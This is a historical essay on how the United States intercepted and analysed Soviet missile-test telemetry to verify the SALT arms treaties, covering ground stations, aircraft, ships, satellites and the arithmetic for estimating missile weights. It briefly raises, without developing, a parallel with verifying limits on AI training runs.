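# Missile-test telemetry, the SALT II limit on encryption, and whether AI training runs emit a comparable signal

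## Missile tests, arms limits and checking without inspectors

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. During the Cold War, the United States recorded the telemetry of Soviet missiles from outside Soviet territory and used it to work out what the missiles could do, a practice called telemetry intelligence, or TELINT. Once the two countries began to agree limits on their long-range nuclear weapons, TELINT became one of the ways the United States checked Soviet compliance. SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, restricted each side's freedom to encrypt its telemetry. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would face a similar problem, because they would have to check work done inside closed data centres. It is an open question whether that work gives off any signal that outsiders could use.

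### A test flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies for about half an hour but runs its main engines only for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. Its two or three stacked rocket stages burn out and drop away in turn, and the last one pushes the payload above the atmosphere at roughly seven kilometres per second. The payload then coasts through space for most of the flight. It falls back through the atmosphere in the last minute or so, called reentry. At that speed, the air in front of the warhead becomes hot enough to destroy it, so the warhead travels inside a protective shell called the reentry vehicle. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies in much the same way but is launched from a tube in a submarine.

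The first ICBMs carried one reentry vehicle each. During the 1970s both countries fielded missiles with several, which have an extra phase between boost and coasting. A small platform with its own engine separates from the last stage, points itself, and releases one reentry vehicle, then changes its speed slightly and releases the next, until each is on a path to its own target. Reentry vehicles released this way are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Under the definition in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), the vehicles must go to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories after separating from the booster, so a missile that only scatters several warheads around one target does not qualify.

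Engineers can't test every part of a missile's flight on the ground. A test stand can run an engine, but it can't separate two stages at high speed in thin air or bring a reentry vehicle in from space. Engineers also need many flights to measure reliability. A missile that fails one time in four still has about a one-in-eighteen chance of ten successes in a row, so even ten straight successes leave considerable doubt. They need repeated flights to measure accuracy too, because only actual impact points show how widely the missiles scatter. In *Breakout Warning* (1977), a top-secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Rand Corporation analyst Robert Perry put the time needed to develop and deploy a new ICBM at four to eight years. He added that the Soviets customarily tested a major system extensively before producing it, though several Soviet aircraft had gone straight from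 drawing board to factory during the Second World War.

Every test flight destroys the missile, so if something goes wrong, the engineers have little to go on except the data it transmitted before then. So that they have this data, they fit test missiles with sensors for measurements such as acceleration, fuel level, pressure and temperature. Each stream of measurements is called a channel, and an onboard transmitter sends many channels together. When the missile is hundreds of kilometres up, anyone else with a suitable antenna in line of sight can also receive the signal.

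Testing was also about the hardest part of a missile programme to hide, since design and manufacture happen indoors. Perry thought a determined government could conceal most of the steps towards a new strategic weapon, with the possible exception of operational testing and the training that follows it. But he thought the Soviet Union might be able to avoid a full test in the case of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that would become an ICBM if a third stage were added. In his view, Soviet engineers could be reasonably sure the combination would work without ever flying the complete missile.

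### Two weights

Arms negotiators cared particularly about a missile's launch-weight and throw-weight. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the weight the missile can send towards its target. In NTI's text of the treaty, it is the combined weight of the reentry vehicle or vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and the "penetration aids", meaning decoys and similar devices for getting past a missile defence. The drafters had to distinguish the releasing mechanism from another rocket stage, and for some kinds of device they set the dividing line at 1,000 metres per second of added velocity.

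Throw-weight matters because it limits how many warheads a missile can carry and how heavy they can be. A government with throw-weight to spare can add warheads later without building new missiles. Throw-weight is also hard to check, because a satellite photograph shows the size of a silo, and sometimes of a missile, but not the weight of the payload. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* reports that in October 1969 an Air Force captain named John Meceda read the summary report of the American officials preparing for the first arms talks, and noticed that it called for control of throw-weight but included no method for verifying it.

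### Inspectors and espionage

The obvious way to check an arms limit is to send inspectors, and the United States asked for this in every arms negotiation from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a conference paper, traces this argument through talks on nuclear tests, troop cuts in Europe and weapons in space. Soviet diplomats did not object to inspection in principle, since they accepted it for installations on the moon and for other countries' territory.

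Perry attributed part of the Soviet refusal to old Russian habits of secrecy. He also quoted a plainer explanation from John Newhouse, a historian of the talks. The United States concealed rather little, so Soviet inspectors would have learned little there, while American inspectors stood to learn a lot in the Soviet Union. The exchange would therefore have put the Soviet government at a disadvantage whatever its habits. Soviet negotiators also objected, Perry reported in the secret study, that an inspector with a right to visit suspicious sites could claim access to any site he was curious about. The most they would discuss was a clause that let one side request an inspection and the other refuse it.

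In November 1961, during talks on banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Soviet negotiators proposed that each country rely on its "existing national technical means" instead of inspectors. This was reasonable for an atmospheric ban, since instruments of the time could detect such explosions from a distance. Missiles were harder to monitor until American satellites began to photograph them. The first successful satellite mission flew in August 1960, and by 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was arguing that satellites could count missile launchers well enough for a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed in 1968, partly because they feared that an accusation based on satellite evidence alone would reveal the whole collection system. The United States officially kept asking for inspectors until 1970, when the Soviet Union refused to consider the idea any further.

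### What SALT I promised

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs. American officials had done a great deal of research on ways to check compliance without access to the other side's territory, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Both agreements contain the same three short paragraphs on checking. Each country would check compliance by its own national technical means, used consistently with generally recognized principles of international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. A last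 sentence exempted current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private, to handle questions about compliance.

Neither text defines national technical means. The term roughly covers a country's own satellites, radars and listening stations, but Perry, who remarked on its "precise vagueness", took it to mean satellites and a few large ground radars. The Space Review also counts airborne and ground-based collectors. The difference mattered for telemetry because the United States did much of its listening from the ground, in countries near the Soviet border. In March 1972, American agencies were divided over whether to put on record that existing collection practices were legal. Major Harold Coyle, who followed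 the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency in charge of American spy satellites, wrote that month that without some such statement the Soviets might one day challenge satellites or "third country ground stations".

The legal protection was also weaker than it looks. In *Breakout Part I*, a draft report that the NRO released in June 2025, William Harris, another Rand analyst, pointed out that the clauses protect only the checking of the agreements themselves. They gave almost no protection to a satellite collecting anything else, and a government could hide a weapon outside the limits without violating them. Harris also worried about the phrase on international law, which the Soviets had contributed, because Soviet lawyers had long distinguished peaceful observation from espionage. Soviet delegates explained informally that the U-2, the American spy plane that the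 Soviet Union shot down in 1960, was espionage, and the Americans didn't ask why. By 1970, Perry noted, the best American satellites took pictures from 140 kilometres up that were about as detailed as the U-2's from 25. The satellites would therefore also count as espionage if the Soviet objection to the U-2 was based on the detail of its pictures.

The three paragraphs do not mention telemetry. In 1969 American planners had considered whether to ask for a ban on altering or suppressing it, but SALT I has no such provision, and the general clause on concealment was a weak substitute. The clause applied only where concealment impeded the checking of an agreed limit, and SALT I mostly limited the number of launchers, which satellites could photograph. Lew Allen, the general who ran the NRO's satellite programmes on the West Coast, described one gap in 1972. Soviet engineers might test a forbidden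 anti-missile weapon disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile and send no telemetry. The United States would have no grounds for protest, because operational tests of anti-aircraft missiles often sent none.

### Why both governments kept quiet

Early in his presidency, John F. Kennedy ordered secrecy for the whole satellite programme. He feared that the Soviet Union, having shot down a U-2, would go after satellites next, especially if the United States boasted of them. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, collected the documents on what followed. In June 1972 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wanted to admit that the satellites existed, since everyone who followed the subject knew it and Congress was about to ask how anyone could check SALT I. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided against it. Within days Richard Helms,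 the director of central intelligence, reminded officials not to elaborate on the phrase "national technical means". His memorandum, NRO's *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972), notes that Nixon's own message to Congress had slipped by saying that the agreement would protect a satellite in orbit.

The NRO wanted "the least amount of spotlight" on its programme, according to one of its internal papers on ratification, which it has since released. NASA's administrator had suggested a separate, openly declared satellite for checking treaties, but nothing came of it. Perry thought people had hardly considered one drawback of secrecy. To stop a violation, the United States would have to reveal that it knew of it, and perhaps how it knew, and the evidence might be worth less than the technique it exposed.

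The Soviet government had its own reasons for wanting a vague phrase. In 1960 a Soviet jurist, G. Zhukov, had argued in a Moscow journal that spying by satellite was unlawful. The Soviet Union later launched its own reconnaissance satellites, and by 1970 American negotiators could see that its delegation wanted to protect them. A vague phrase let Moscow protect them without withdrawing its lawyers' argument or telling its public that American satellites were photographing the country. It probably also suited both sides that neither knew exactly how much the other could see. Perry suspected that Soviet officials had underestimated the American satellites when they signed SALT I, and he took the spread of Soviet concealment after 1972 as a sign that they had since realized their mistake.

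President Carter first publicly acknowledged the photographic satellites in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978, because he needed a doubtful public to believe that the government could check SALT II. The government did not admit to collecting signals from space until 1996. JUMPSEAT, a series of signals-intercepting satellites launched between 1971 and 1987 chiefly to gather data on foreign weapon tests, remained classified until a memorandum of 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026). The last of them went out of service in 2006.

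### SALT II in outline

Photographs have an advantage over intercepted signals because a country can avoid them only by hiding things, whereas an interceptor gets only what the sender chooses to transmit. Perry noted in 1977 that, apart from imagery, American national technical means ultimately depended on Soviet cooperation, and that encryption and good discipline could probably shut off much of what they collected. SALT II tried to address this for telemetry by repeating the SALT I paragraphs on non-interference and concealment and adding an agreed understanding that restricted the encryption of telemetry where it impeded verification.

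Talks on SALT II began in November 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a framework that allowed each side up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The final treaty also limited launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads per missile, and it allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

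SALT II never came into force. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Later that year he announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 President Reagan promised, on the same condition, to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements. He accused the Soviet Union of violating its commitment in 1984 and 1985 but kept to the arrangement. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 had it been in force. On 26 May 1986 Reagan abandoned the arrangement, declaring that the United States would base decisions about its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure".

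## How the United States intercepted Soviet telemetry

Missiles transmit telemetry at frequencies where radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so an antenna on the ground picks up nothing until the missile has climbed above the horizon. Soviet engineers launched their early ICBMs from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, now better known as Baikonur, which is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. How much of a flight the United States could record depended mainly on where it could put its antennas, and therefore on which of the Soviet Union's neighbours would host them.

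### How high the missile had to climb

An antenna at sea level can receive a missile's signal once the missile rises to the straight line that runs from the antenna, just grazing the Earth's surface, into space. If R is the Earth's radius, d the distance to the missile and h the missile's height when it reaches that line, Pythagoras' theorem gives (R + h)² = R² + d². Since h is small compared with R, this simplifies to h ≈ d² / 2R. At twice the distance, the missile must therefore be about four times as high.

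The calculation needs two adjustments. Air thins with height, which bends radio waves slightly downward. Engineers usually allow for this by using four-thirds of the Earth's true radius, about 8,500 km instead of 6,371 km, which makes 2R about 17,000 km. A station on a mountain also has a more distant horizon, √(2Rs) away for a station at height s. Only the distance beyond that horizon counts, so h = (d − √(2Rs))² / 2R.

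The CIA's station at Kabkan, on a mountain in north-eastern Iran, stood at 6,500 feet (1.98 km). It was about 1,030 km from Tyuratam, going by the coordinates in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases in Iran* (2024). Its radio horizon was √(17,000 × 1.98), or about 183 km, away. A missile over Tyuratam was 847 km beyond that horizon, so it had to climb to 847² / 17,000, or about 42 km, to come into the station's line of sight. If the station had been at sea level, the missile would have had to climb about 20 km higher, to 62 km. The same calculation gives much greater heights for other stations, treating them as if they stood at sea level.

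| Station | Distance to Tyuratam | Height at which the missile appears, four-thirds rule | Same, with no bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabkan, Iran | 1,030 km | 42 km | 60 km |
| Behshahr, Iran | 1,310 km | 100 km | 140 km |
| Peshawar, Pakistan | 1,500 km | 130 km | 180 km |
| Sinop, Turkey | 2,280 km | 310 km | 430 km |

The true figures lie between the last two columns. For the distant stations they are probably closer to the last column, because most of the bending happens in the lowest few kilometres of air and the four-thirds rule overstates the bending for a target far above that layer. The mountains north of Peshawar would have further restricted the view from there.

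Large liquid-fuelled missiles of the period dropped their first stage at very roughly 50 to 80 km. Operators at Kabkan could hope to record the end of the first stage's burn, but at Behshahr the first stage had usually separated before the station picked up the signal. By the time Sinop could receive it, the missile had probably finished boosting altogether, especially since it was flying east, away from Turkey, and had to climb even higher to come into the station's line of sight. Analysts needed data from the first stage's burn to estimate launch-weight, because that stage lifts the whole weight of the missile.

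A plane 20 km up and as far from Tyuratam as Kabkan would pick up the missile's signal once the missile had climbed to only about 12 km, earlier than Kabkan could. In 1959 a U-2 flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded telemetry from the first stage of an ICBM, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. But a plane could not stay up for weeks waiting for a launch, so it had to be in the right place when one happened.

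### Turkey and the first recordings

American interest in Soviet telemetry began with German engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken after the Second World War and sent home in the early 1950s. They reported that Soviet missiles might still use a nine-channel telemetry system from the German V-2 rocket. In late 1954 a CIA specialist argued that existing sites in Turkey could probably receive telemetry from Kapustin Yar, the range near the Volga where the Soviets tested their shorter-range missiles. *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), an official history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, describes what followed.

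The Army's operators at Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, spent months searching for a guidance signal that they expected at 605 megahertz. They never found it, perhaps because it was too weak or stayed below the horizon, or because the missiles didn't use it. But on 20 June 1956 they recorded 16 channels of telemetry at 61 megahertz from a short-range missile that Western analysts called the SS-1. A month later the Americans intercepted a 48-channel signal of a kind that the Soviets later used in early ICBMs and spacecraft. Both systems derived from wartime German designs, but the Soviets designed later ones themselves.

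Operators often didn't know which frequency to expect, so they used motorized receivers that swept back and forth across a band. Recording the signals was also difficult, and the singer Bing Crosby helped solve that problem. He wanted to record his weekly radio show instead of performing it live, and in 1947 his production company adopted German magnetic-tape technology that an American, Jack Mullin, had brought home from the war. Crosby hired Mullin and invested in Ampex, which was improving the same machines. By 1950 they had a recorder fast enough for telemetry. The government first used it for its own missile tests in the Pacific, and the intelligence agencies adopted it later.

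Until early 1958 all the useful recordings came from Turkey and from two types of aircraft. The ground sites were Sinop and two Air Force stations, Samsun and Trabzon. Samsun concentrated on Kapustin Yar, and Trabzon, farther east, on Tyuratam. Trabzon was about 2,000 km from the launch pads, so a missile would have been more than 200 km up before the station could receive its signal. From 1955 the Air Force also had a large radar at Diyarbakir in south-eastern Turkey, which could detect launches from Kapustin Yar whether or not the missiles sent telemetry. According to Aerospace America (2012), the radar was part of the first systematic American effort to follow Soviet rocketry by technical means.

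### The Iranian stations

In 1956 the CIA decided that it could listen to Kapustin Yar from northern Iran. It set up a clandestine post, code-named EGGSHELL, at the Shah's hunting palace outside Behshahr, near the Caspian Sea. The post became operational in 1958 and began collecting telemetry from Tyuratam in 1959. Staff came on temporary assignments at first, but the post later became a permanent base and was renamed TACKSMAN I. TACKSMAN II, at Kabkan, followed in 1964.

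Philip McCabe, a former Air Force sergeant, told *The New York Times* in March 1979 that he had worked at both stations for the CIA. In the interview, which FAS reprints, he said that 15 to 18 Americans ran Kabkan with the help of Iranian technicians, clerks, cooks and guards, while three or four more rested at a base in the valley that had an airstrip. A plane from Tehran brought supplies twice a week and took the recordings away. After an important test, a staff member carried the tapes himself so that they reached the United States within 29 hours.

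The Soviet government knew about the station. Soviet aircraft, which had Iranian permission to cross the country, sometimes flew a few hundred feet above it and photographed the antennas. McCabe said that the size and shape of an antenna showed which frequencies the Americans were monitoring, and that Soviet engineers then tried various ways to trick the Americans or cut them off.

The Iranian stations collected more than telemetry. Eugene Poteat, a CIA engineer, remembered from his time at Cape Canaveral that a missile in flight had once reflected the signal of a radar far beyond the horizon. In a project called MELODY, he and his colleagues at the Caspian station pointed their antennas at Soviet missiles during tests and picked up reflected signals from the radars tracking them. Over the years, Poteat wrote, MELODY intercepted signals from virtually all the ground-based Soviet missile-tracking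 radars, including those at an anti-missile test range nearly a thousand miles away. In 1977 the CIA also installed a telescope at Kabkan to detect lasers that Soviet scientists might point at satellites, but it had trouble with its mounting and never went into service, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*.

The Air Force station at Peshawar, Pakistan, filled part of the gap to the east. It began producing useful data on Tyuratam in 1959, and the NSA installed a larger system there, BANKHEAD I, in 1962. Such equipment was hard to maintain abroad. BANKHEAD I and its counterpart in Japan both fell short of their goals, and the NSA turned increasingly to contractors, who could keep experienced people in one place longer than the armed services could.

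### Where the warheads came down

Soviet ICBMs launched from Tyuratam usually landed on Kamchatka, the peninsula on the Soviet Pacific coast. Shemya, a small island at the far end of Alaska's Aleutian chain, was close enough for the US Army to receive their signals as they came down. A sergeant named Clampett built the Army's first station there by assembling equipment in an unused hut. On 30 January 1958, five months after the first successful Soviet ICBM test, the station, nicknamed "Fort Clampett", recorded the first telemetry from an ICBM's reentry. A contractor had built a proper replacement by late 1959, when a storm with winds of over 100 knots blew the original building and its antennas into the sea and wrecked two Navy collection planes.

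In 1967 the NSA added a system called HARDBALL, with four horn-shaped antennas under a protective dome. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) explains that the equipment used the incoming signal to keep the antennas pointed at the missile or satellite. This solved a problem from the 1950s, when operators could barely follow such fast targets with ordinary antennas and receivers.

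The horizon also limited coverage from Shemya, which lies about 930 km from the Kamchatka impact area. By the formula above, a falling reentry vehicle dropped below its horizon at an altitude of about 50 km, before reaching the densest part of the atmosphere. Aircraft could follow it much further down. From 1961, four modified Navy EA-3Bs flew from Shemya towards Kamchatka under the name SEABRINE. Navy crews flew the aircraft and Army operators ran the telemetry receivers. By 1968 the Air Force had three larger aircraft, called COBRA BALL, which recorded telemetry, communications and optical data together. On the launch side, modified EB-47 bombers flew from Turkey, but they did not capture telemetry from the first stages of missiles launched from Tyuratam. A 1965 proposal to use a higher-flying RB-57F to capture it failed.

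Soviet missiles tested to their full range flew past Kamchatka and came down in the open Pacific, where only ships could be sure of being nearby. The Navy stationed four small destroyer escorts in Hawaii for this work. Two much larger ships, the *General H.H. Arnold* and the *General Hoyt S. Vandenberg*, normally followed American tests but went to the Pacific several times a year when Soviet tests seemed likely. Mark Borgerson, who served on the destroyer escorts, recalls that the crews also tried to retrieve floating debris.

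According to an officer's account on the website of the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, the crew of the *McMorris* usually had 15 to 20 minutes between a warning and the missile's arrival. The captain steered for the middle of the predicted impact area, which the Americans worked out from the positions of Soviet ships waiting to observe the same test. When the missile was about ten minutes away, the operators started their recorders and began searching for the signal. A tape lasted only about fifteen minutes, and they did not want to change reels during reentry.

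### Satellites

Satellites can intercept signals from beyond a ground station's horizon, and they need no host country. Charles Tevis, a government specialist in missile intelligence, had argued since the early 1960s for using them to intercept telemetry. The first, PUNDIT, flew in October 1963. Three more were launched by April 1965, but one failed to reach orbit.

The early satellites collected little telemetry. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place for only a few minutes, so a launch had to coincide with a pass. Even then, the receiver picked up Soviet transmissions of every kind at once. A company run by William Perry, an engineer and later secretary of defense, studied the unwanted signals and built filters to remove them. The two satellites that carried these filters, launched in 1967 and 1969 under the name SAVANT, did better.

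In 1963, Albert Wheelon of the CIA proposed a different solution, a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator. At that height a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same part of it. It can receive signals from a test range nearly all the time, even while the missile is on its pad. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so telemetry reaching the satellite is more than a thousand times weaker than at Kabkan, and the satellite needs a very large antenna to collect it. The proposal became RHYOLITE, whose first spacecraft reached its orbit in June 1970, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eavesdroppers in Disguise*. Communications intelligence later became a significant part of the programme's work. RHYOLITE still needed a foreign ground station to receive its data, but the station was in Australia, which was politically safer than Turkey, Pakistan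 or Iran.

### Warning of a launch

Most of these collectors needed advance warning of a launch, because planes had to take off, ships had to move and operators had to load fresh tape. The warning often came from intercepted communications. A long-range test involves many people along thousands of kilometres of range, who have to talk to one another beforehand. American listeners who followed that traffic could often tell that a launch was coming, and they alerted the aircraft. According to The Space Review, RHYOLITE's controllers probably got similar notice from CANYON, a separate series of satellites that intercepted communications.

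During the 1950s no one was in charge of passing such warnings on. The Army, Air Force, Navy, CIA and NSA all collected or analysed telemetry, and Bernard describes coordination among them as "minimal at best, competitive at worst". They disagreed even on whether telemetry counted as communications or electronic intelligence, which affected who could handle it and under what secrecy rules. In 1959 a government board decided that telemetry was electronic intelligence. By then the NSA was responsible for all the Defense Department's work on it.

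The NSA set up a round-the-clock missile watch centre in 1958. In 1964 this became the Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center (DEFSMAC), which the NSA ran jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Its staff combined warnings from every source, alerted ground stations, ships and aircraft, and sent out a first assessment after each launch. By 1965 the NSA was receiving Soviet tracking data almost as the flights took place, so the centre's staff could direct other collectors towards a missile already in the air.

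The counts from these years show that the work grew, although they measure different things. Bernard gives 18 Soviet missile and space events detected through telemetry in 1956, 45 in 1957, 67 in 1958 and 91 in 1959. Only 19 of the 221 were ICBM flights, 4 in 1958 and 15 in 1959. An NSA manager gave higher figures in an August 1959 talk, 54 reported intercepts in 1956 and 150 in 1957, presumably because several sites often recorded the same flight. DEFSMAC later counted launches, whether or not anyone recorded their telemetry. According to The Space Review, it logged 174 missile launches in 1964 and 1,045 in 1978. ICBMs and SLBMs accounted for 48 of the launches in 1964 and 108 in 1978, so most of the growth was in other missiles.

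Even the pace of testing was useful to know. In the late 1950s, American agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, a dispute known as the "missile gap". The telemetry suggested that the Soviet programme was still in development and moving at a measured pace, not rushing to deploy. Analysts later settled the dispute with satellite photographs, which showed four Soviet ICBMs instead of the hundreds that some had feared.

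### Sites lost before 1979

Most of the ground stations depended on host governments that could withdraw their permission. Some reconnaissance flights from Pakistan ended in 1965, when Pakistan went to war with India. Pakistan did not renew the ten-year lease at Peshawar when it ran out in 1968, and the Americans had left by 1970. The Iranian stations and a system called RAINFALL, probably a satellite programme, took over much of Peshawar's work.

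In 1975 the United States closed STONEHOUSE, a station in Ethiopia with two huge dishes that received telemetry from Soviet probes to the Moon and planets, because civil unrest had made it unsafe. No other NSA station was in the right place for that work, so the agency had to turn to its British counterpart, GCHQ. Operations in Turkey also stopped that year, after Congress imposed an arms embargo on the country, and did not resume for three years.

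After these losses, Kabkan and Behshahr were the only American ground stations within 1,500 km of Tyuratam that appear in the declassified record. Both were still working while negotiators were finishing SALT II, but the Iranian revolution closed them in early 1979.

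## How analysts worked out a missile's weight and design from its telemetry

Technicians separated the channels on a tape from an intercept station, and analysts then looked at each channel as a trace, a line drawn against time. Soviet engineers worked from the same kind of traces, but they also had a key listing what each channel measured and calibrations for converting the height of a trace into units of pressure, temperature or flow. American analysts had neither. According to Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, there could be hundreds of traces, and the analysts had to unscramble them before they could learn anything from them.

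David Brandwein explained how analysts did this in *Telemetry Analysis* (1964), an article in the CIA's secret in-house journal. He knew what American engineers measured on their own missiles because he had worked in the late 1950s for Space Technology Laboratories, part of the company that oversaw the engineering of the US Air Force's ICBMs.

### Finding the acceleration channel

Analysts started from what a missile engineer would want to know. Every test needs measurements of acceleration and combustion chamber pressure. All the major Soviet missiles up to 1964 burned a liquid fuel with a liquid oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen. In a typical engine, a small burner called a gas generator spins a turbine, which drives pumps that force both liquids into the chamber. Engineers testing such an engine will probably measure the pressure on either side of each pump, the pressure in the gas generator,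 the speed of the turbine and the flow of each liquid. Brandwein and his colleagues therefore searched the Soviet telemetry traces for counterparts of the American traces.

The general shape of a trace is weak evidence of what it measures. Among the typical shapes Bernard shows, a flat line could be the level in a full fuel tank, a sudden step could be a heater switching on, and a steady slope could be a battery running down, but many other things could produce the same lines. Acceleration is easier to recognize because its curve follows from simple physics.

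Suppose an engine produces a constant thrust F and burns a constant weight of propellant, w, every second. If the missile weighs W when the engine starts, it weighs W − wt after t seconds. Its acceleration, in multiples of the Earth's gravity (g), is the thrust divided by the weight:

a = F / (W − wt)

Dividing the top and bottom by w and rearranging gives:

a(W/w − t) = F/w

Neither fraction changes while the engine burns. Brandwein called them K1 and K2 and wrote the equation as a(K1 − t) = K2. K1 is the time the engine would take to burn the missile's entire weight if all of it were propellant. K2 is the specific impulse, the thrust the engine gets from each pound of propellant burned per second. It depends mainly on the chemical energy of the propellants, so it is a clue to what they are.

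The graph of acceleration against time is a hyperbola. It climbs slowly at first and then more steeply, because the same thrust is pushing less and less weight. The reciprocal, 1/a, falls in a straight line and would reach zero at t = K1. Analysts can find K1 without knowing the scale of the readings, because multiplying every reading by the same number changes K2 but not K1. Gravity doesn't affect the curve, because an accelerometer in flight measures only the push of the engine and the drag of the air. The curve fits upper stages best, because lower down, drag acts on the missile and the thrust grows as the outside air thins.

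The acceleration trace then helped analysts identify others. Thrust is proportional to the pressure in the combustion chamber, so any small irregularity in the engine's burning appears in both the acceleration and pressure traces. A trace that had the same bumps at the same moments but otherwise stayed level was probably chamber pressure.

Engine shutdown helped analysts sort out the rest. When the engine stops, the pressures in the pipes and pumps fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy, fast-spinning turbine takes four to eight seconds to coast to a stop. A recording that included a shutdown was therefore much more useful than one that did not.

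Once analysts had identified even a few of the measurements in the telemetry, they could compare a flight with earlier ones and judge whether it belonged to a known series or was testing something new. With a fair sample of telemetry from the powered part of the flight, they could usually tell whether the missile burned liquid or solid fuel, how many stages it had, and roughly what fraction of its weight was payload.

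### What the curve gives

Brandwein's example is a two-stage missile whose first stage shuts down 100 seconds into the flight. The missile then coasts for five seconds and its acceleration drops to zero, which shows the analyst where zero is on the trace. The second stage ignites at 105 seconds and stops at 250. Small engines called verniers then trim the final speed for ten seconds, which produces a low plateau on the trace. Because the missile's weight hardly changes in that time, the height of the plateau divided by the height just before shutdown is the verniers' share of the thrust. At 270 seconds, small rockets push the empty stage away from the payload, which causes a short dip below zero.

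If the analyst extends the second stage's curve past 250 seconds, as though the engine had gone on burning, it rises to infinity at 308 seconds, when the missile would have burned its whole weight, payload included. The engine burns the same weight every second, so the weight burned is proportional to the burn time. The stage burned propellant for 145 seconds (250 − 105), and the weight left at burnout would have lasted another 58 seconds (308 − 250). That remaining weight was therefore 58/145, or 0.40, of the weight of propellant burned.

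On a trace with an unknown scale, a reading of 24 units at ignition would rise to about 37 units halfway through the burn and 84 at the end. Only the ratio of the last reading to the first, here 3.5, matters. The result is fairly tolerant of error. If noise on the tape led the analyst to measure the ratio as 3.4, the result would be 0.42.

The 0.40 is an upper limit on the payload, since the weight left at burnout includes the empty stage, with its tanks and engine. It is also only a ratio, so the table shows results from the same curve for three assumed propellant weights. The last two columns give the payload if the empty stage weighs 8 or 15 per cent as much as its propellant.

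| Propellant burned (assumed) | Weight left at burnout | Payload, light stage (8%) | Payload, heavy stage (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kg | 4,000 kg | 3,200 kg | 2,500 kg |
| 20,000 kg | 8,000 kg | 6,400 kg | 5,000 kg |
| 40,000 kg | 16,000 kg | 12,800 kg | 10,000 kg |

All three missiles would have produced the same telemetry trace. To tell them apart, an analyst needs one actual weight or a way to calculate one. How heavily Soviet engineers built the stages matters less, but it still changes the payload by more than a fifth.

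Once analysts know one actual weight, they can work out the weights of the stages below it. In the middle row, the second stage and its payload weigh 28,000 kg at ignition. Suppose the first stage burned for 100 seconds and its extended curve reached infinity 50 seconds later, which means that the missile's weight at first-stage burnout was half the weight of the first stage's propellant. That remaining weight is the 28,000 kg above the first stage plus the empty first stage itself. If the empty stage again weighs 8 per cent as much as its propellant, the propellant weighs about 66,700 kg and the whole missile weighs 100,000 kg at lift-off. If the second stage held twice as much propellant, the missile would weigh 200,000 kg. Analysts used this reasoning to estimate the launch-weights and throw-weights that SALT II later limited, and similar estimates figured in the dispute over the SS-25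 in the 1980s.

### From ratios to pounds

The accelerometer was one of the few instruments analysts could calibrate, because it reads exactly 1 g while the missile stands on its pad. If the trace in the example stood at 16 units on the pad, 24 units at ignition meant 1.5 g. K1 is the 203 seconds from 105 to 308, so K2 would be 1.5 × 203, or about 305 seconds.

But the pad was always below the horizon of the American stations. Operators rarely picked up a missile's signal before lift-off, and only when unusual weather trapped the radio waves near the ground and carried them around the Earth's curve. Otherwise, analysts had to calculate the entire flight. They fed a computer what they knew or could guess, including the launch site, the times of staging and burnout, the speed and position at burnout, the way the missile tilted as it climbed, and its drag. They then looked for the scale that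 made the accelerations add up to the right flight. This method could be used more often but had many more sources of error.

Engines of the time that burned nitric acid achieved a specific impulse of very roughly 290 seconds in a vacuum, and those that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen roughly 310. An error of 7 per cent in the scale was enough to mistake one for the other, so analysts also looked at the levels in the two propellant tanks. If the tanks are equally wide, which Brandwein called a reasonable assumption, and the level in one drops twice as fast as in the other, the engine is burning two volumes of one liquid for each volume of the other. That ratio suits nitric acid, whereas liquid oxygen burns efficiently with the common fuels at ratios below 1.6:1.

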